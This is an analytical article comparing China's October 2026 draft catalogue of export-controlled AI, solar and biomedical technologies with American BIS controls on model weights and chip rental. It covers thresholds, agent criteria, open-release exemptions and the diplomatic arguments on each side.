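China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Fourteen would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list. Their Announcement No. 48 invited comments until 15 November.

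The magazine Nanfengchuang described the technical criteria in Rong Zhihui's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No escape now: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world", 2026). A company could not export a large model trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. Training on "important data", the category below, would put a model on the restricted list whatever its size. A model's core technology would also need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

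- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it had at least 2 trillion weights;
- its capabilities ranked among the top ten in the world.

The second and third conditions catch efficient models that a compute threshold alone would miss. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights and, like DeepSeek-V3, uses about 5.5 per cent of them on each token. By the 6ND formula, its training would reach 10^26 operations only after about 150 trillion tokens. Training it on the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3 would take about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the compute threshold, but a company would still need a licence to export the model.

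Rong named Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as models with more than 2 trillion weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong placed it in the world's top ten. The draft therefore addresses the weakness that DeepSeek had exposed in the American threshold. But a top-ten ranking measures a model's competitive position, not its danger. Ten models will always meet that condition, even if they are harmless, and a dangerous model ranked eleventh could fall outside it. Rong did not explain who would rank the models.

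Other entries in the draft deal more directly with misuse, which the American weight control did not test for. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and would require a licence for technology that helps find software flaws. The biomedical part would ban exports of techniques for genetically modifying disease-causing microbes (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026).

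The draft also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. An agent would need a licence if, for example, it could break a task into at least 20 steps with high accuracy, or choose reliably among 200 outside tools. Exporters could not send agents of this quality abroad if the agents mainly serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Further entries cover the design of advanced chips and the technology for linking 10,000 or more of them in a cluster.

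### Exemptions and registration

The draft excludes technology that its developers have already published. Companies would get automatic licences for later open releases of restricted models, and MOFCOM expected that they could export almost as soon as they filed. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* ("China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power", 2026) also distinguishes between past and future releases.

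This is less strict than Chen's proposal, which would have required a security assessment for frontier open models. It still gives the state a larger role than BIS had claimed, because American developers needed no licence to publish weights. A Chinese developer would have to tell the government before publishing, and a future government could make the automatic licences harder to get. A model on the prohibited list could not get a licence.

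MOFCOM's spokesperson said that, for companies selling models abroad, the controls would depend mainly on whether restricted technology moved from China to another country. Putting a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers would count as an export. A Chinese company that ran the model in its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence. The controls would not cover access through APIs, websites and apps, or small versions that run on a user's device. The spokesperson also promised automatic licences for having chips made abroad, a much softer policy than the ban officials had discussed in the summer.

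Baidu would therefore need a licence to install the closed ERNIE 5.0 on a Kenyan bank's servers, but not to sell the bank access to the model over the internet. BIS had similarly distinguished between holding a model and using it.

One part of the policy took effect at once. From 16 October, companies had to register with MOFCOM before they sold listed technology to a foreign buyer, licensed it for use abroad or came under foreign control, even if the deal was already under way. Rong linked this requirement to Manus, a Chinese-developed AI agent whose company moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to a takeover by Meta that December. In April 2026, China's planning agency ordered the parties to cancel the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

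DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing within a week, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV. This is early evidence that the ministries meant to allow such exports, although it comes from a state outlet defending the policy.

On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the new controls as proposals. The announcement set no date for the final catalogue, and the duty to register lasts until that catalogue takes effect.

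### MOFCOM's explanation beside the American control

MOFCOM's spokesperson said the controls would guard against technology slipping out of control and spreading improperly. The Chinese word for "spreading", *kuosan*, also usually translates "diffusion" in the American rule's name and "proliferation" in arms control. According to the spokesperson, people could use AI-driven malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence systems and core government networks. Non-state groups or other malicious actors that acquired such technology could endanger China and "the common security of humanity". The spokesperson said the controls would also help keep AI under human control.

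BIS had made much the same argument in January 2025, and MOFCOM had not answered it. The ministry now made the argument itself, and added that China was following common international practice because all major economies had export controls on such technologies.

| | American weight control (4E091), January 2025 | Chinese draft catalogue, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Object controlled | Weights of closed models | Core technology of large models, as well as agents, chip designs, clusters and tools for cyberattacks |
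| Trigger for models | 10^26 training operations, or more once open models had advanced far enough | 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion weights, a world top-ten ranking, or sensitive training data |
| Open-weight exemption | All published weights | Everything already published; automatic licences for later releases of restricted models |
| Online access | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| Reach abroad | All destinations, and weights trained abroad on controlled American chips | Transfers from China to other countries |
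| Stated reason | Help with weapons, cyberattacks and other misuse; American leadership | Loss of control, improper spread, attacks on critical systems |

### Whether the draft undercuts the earlier criticism

The draft makes it hard for China to repeat some of its complaints from January 2025. One was that Washington had stretched the idea of national security to cover ordinary commerce. MOFCOM has now cited national security as a reason to restrict technology for large polysilicon production lines, arguing that solar power has uses in space and defence. This reading of national security is at least as broad as any in the American weight control.

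The charge that safety talk hid a wish for advantage has also weakened. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, said in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the list protected China's economic and technological interests and stopped others from "cherry-picking" its most advanced technologies. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) also cites protecting core technologies alongside national security. Rong called the listed technologies "national core assets" and thought the list would give China a bargaining chip in talks on AI governance.

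Anyone who takes a commercial interest as proof that the American security argument was a pretext would have to conclude the same about the Chinese one. But a critic in 2025 could have been right about the motives of Biden's officials even if China later behaved the same way.

MOFCOM responded that the revision was routine and aimed at no country. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) repeats this for foreign readers and notes that China has adjusted the catalogue regularly since 2001. The decision was less routine than the procedure, however, because the ministries added 23 AI technologies at once and ordered companies to register exports on the day of the announcement, after months of talks about keeping advanced models from foreigners.

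The claim that the list is aimed at no country is stronger. MOFCOM did not sort countries into groups, presume refusal for any of them, or limit how many chips they could buy. The draft is therefore largely consistent with Guo Jiakun's complaint about tiers in January 2025. It is also largely consistent with the complaint about long-arm jurisdiction, since it does not claim control over foreign models made with Chinese technology. The Manus case is a partial exception, because Beijing cancelled the sale of a company based in Singapore.

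China promised easier treatment for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July. Members would get extra help with exports for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. This is far milder than the American tiers, but it rewards countries for joining a body that China created.

Yuyuan Tantian compared the two policies in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* ("What is the 'Chinese AI ban' about?", 2026). It criticised the diffusion rule for treating countries differently and argued that China used objective technical standards instead. It said American policy assumed that advanced AI was safe only if few actors controlled it. But testing a model costs far less than training one, so many governments and researchers could check the risks, especially if they had the weights.

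That is one of the better Chinese arguments against guarding weights, and it applies well to accidents and hidden flaws. It is less convincing on theft and misuse, because a researcher who finds that a published model can help make a weapon cannot take the model back. Yuyuan Tantian also praised the clarity of the 10^26 threshold without mentioning that the American rule had used the same number, or that the rule had exempted open weights.

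Some foreign analysts saw the draft as part of a wider contest. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia called it a response to Western countries' sovereignty requirements for key technologies (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*).

### The American rule of 19 November

BIS released its own rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The rule removed 4E091 and most of the rest of the diffusion rule, including several licence exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Without 4E091, the foreign direct product rule for model weights no longer covers anything. BIS kept the worldwide version of the equivalent rule for advanced chips, so US hardware controls still have the kind of reach that MOFCOM calls long-arm jurisdiction.

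The new controls address the renting of chips. Exporters had needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and BIS reaffirmed this requirement in May 2026, according to the legal note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). But Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others. Yao Xu and Li Chenyao had pointed out in March that checks on a chip's location could not stop this. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* that Megaspeed, the example they used, is now suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

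Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The same applies to customers from other arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and to companies whose ultimate parent is based in any of these places. BIS set the threshold for "significant" at 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Linked data centres that work as a single system count together towards the threshold. The rule also applies if the owner later switches existing chips to this use.

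This is a low threshold for training. On the assumptions used earlier for the diffusion rule's allotments, 760 H100s would take about ten and a half years to perform 10^26 operations and about four months to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3. The limit leaves Chinese companies little room to train anything larger than V3 abroad, whereas a limit just below the frontier would have let them train many useful models there.

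Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes BIS's stated aim of undermining the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. This supports the narrowest Chinese reading of American policy, that it aims to keep frontier AI from China.

Under the rule, Chinese companies that train large closed models on rented chips abroad no longer need a licence under 4E091 to bring the weights home, but the data centre may need a licence to get the chips. The compliance risk therefore now arises earlier, and it also affects smaller models and ordinary commercial services.

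BIS also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a higher risk of diversion there. All five had been in the diffusion rule's middle group. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need these licences, although the exporter must report the sales. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exemption gives American companies a commercial advantage in their competitors' home markets, as Chinese critics had said the original rule did, although BIS can defend it as a matter of trust.

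CICIR's forecast that controls on China would only tighten looks more accurate after this rule than it did after the H200 decision, though it is still wrong about the weights. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster said some of BIS's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements were contestable. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January.
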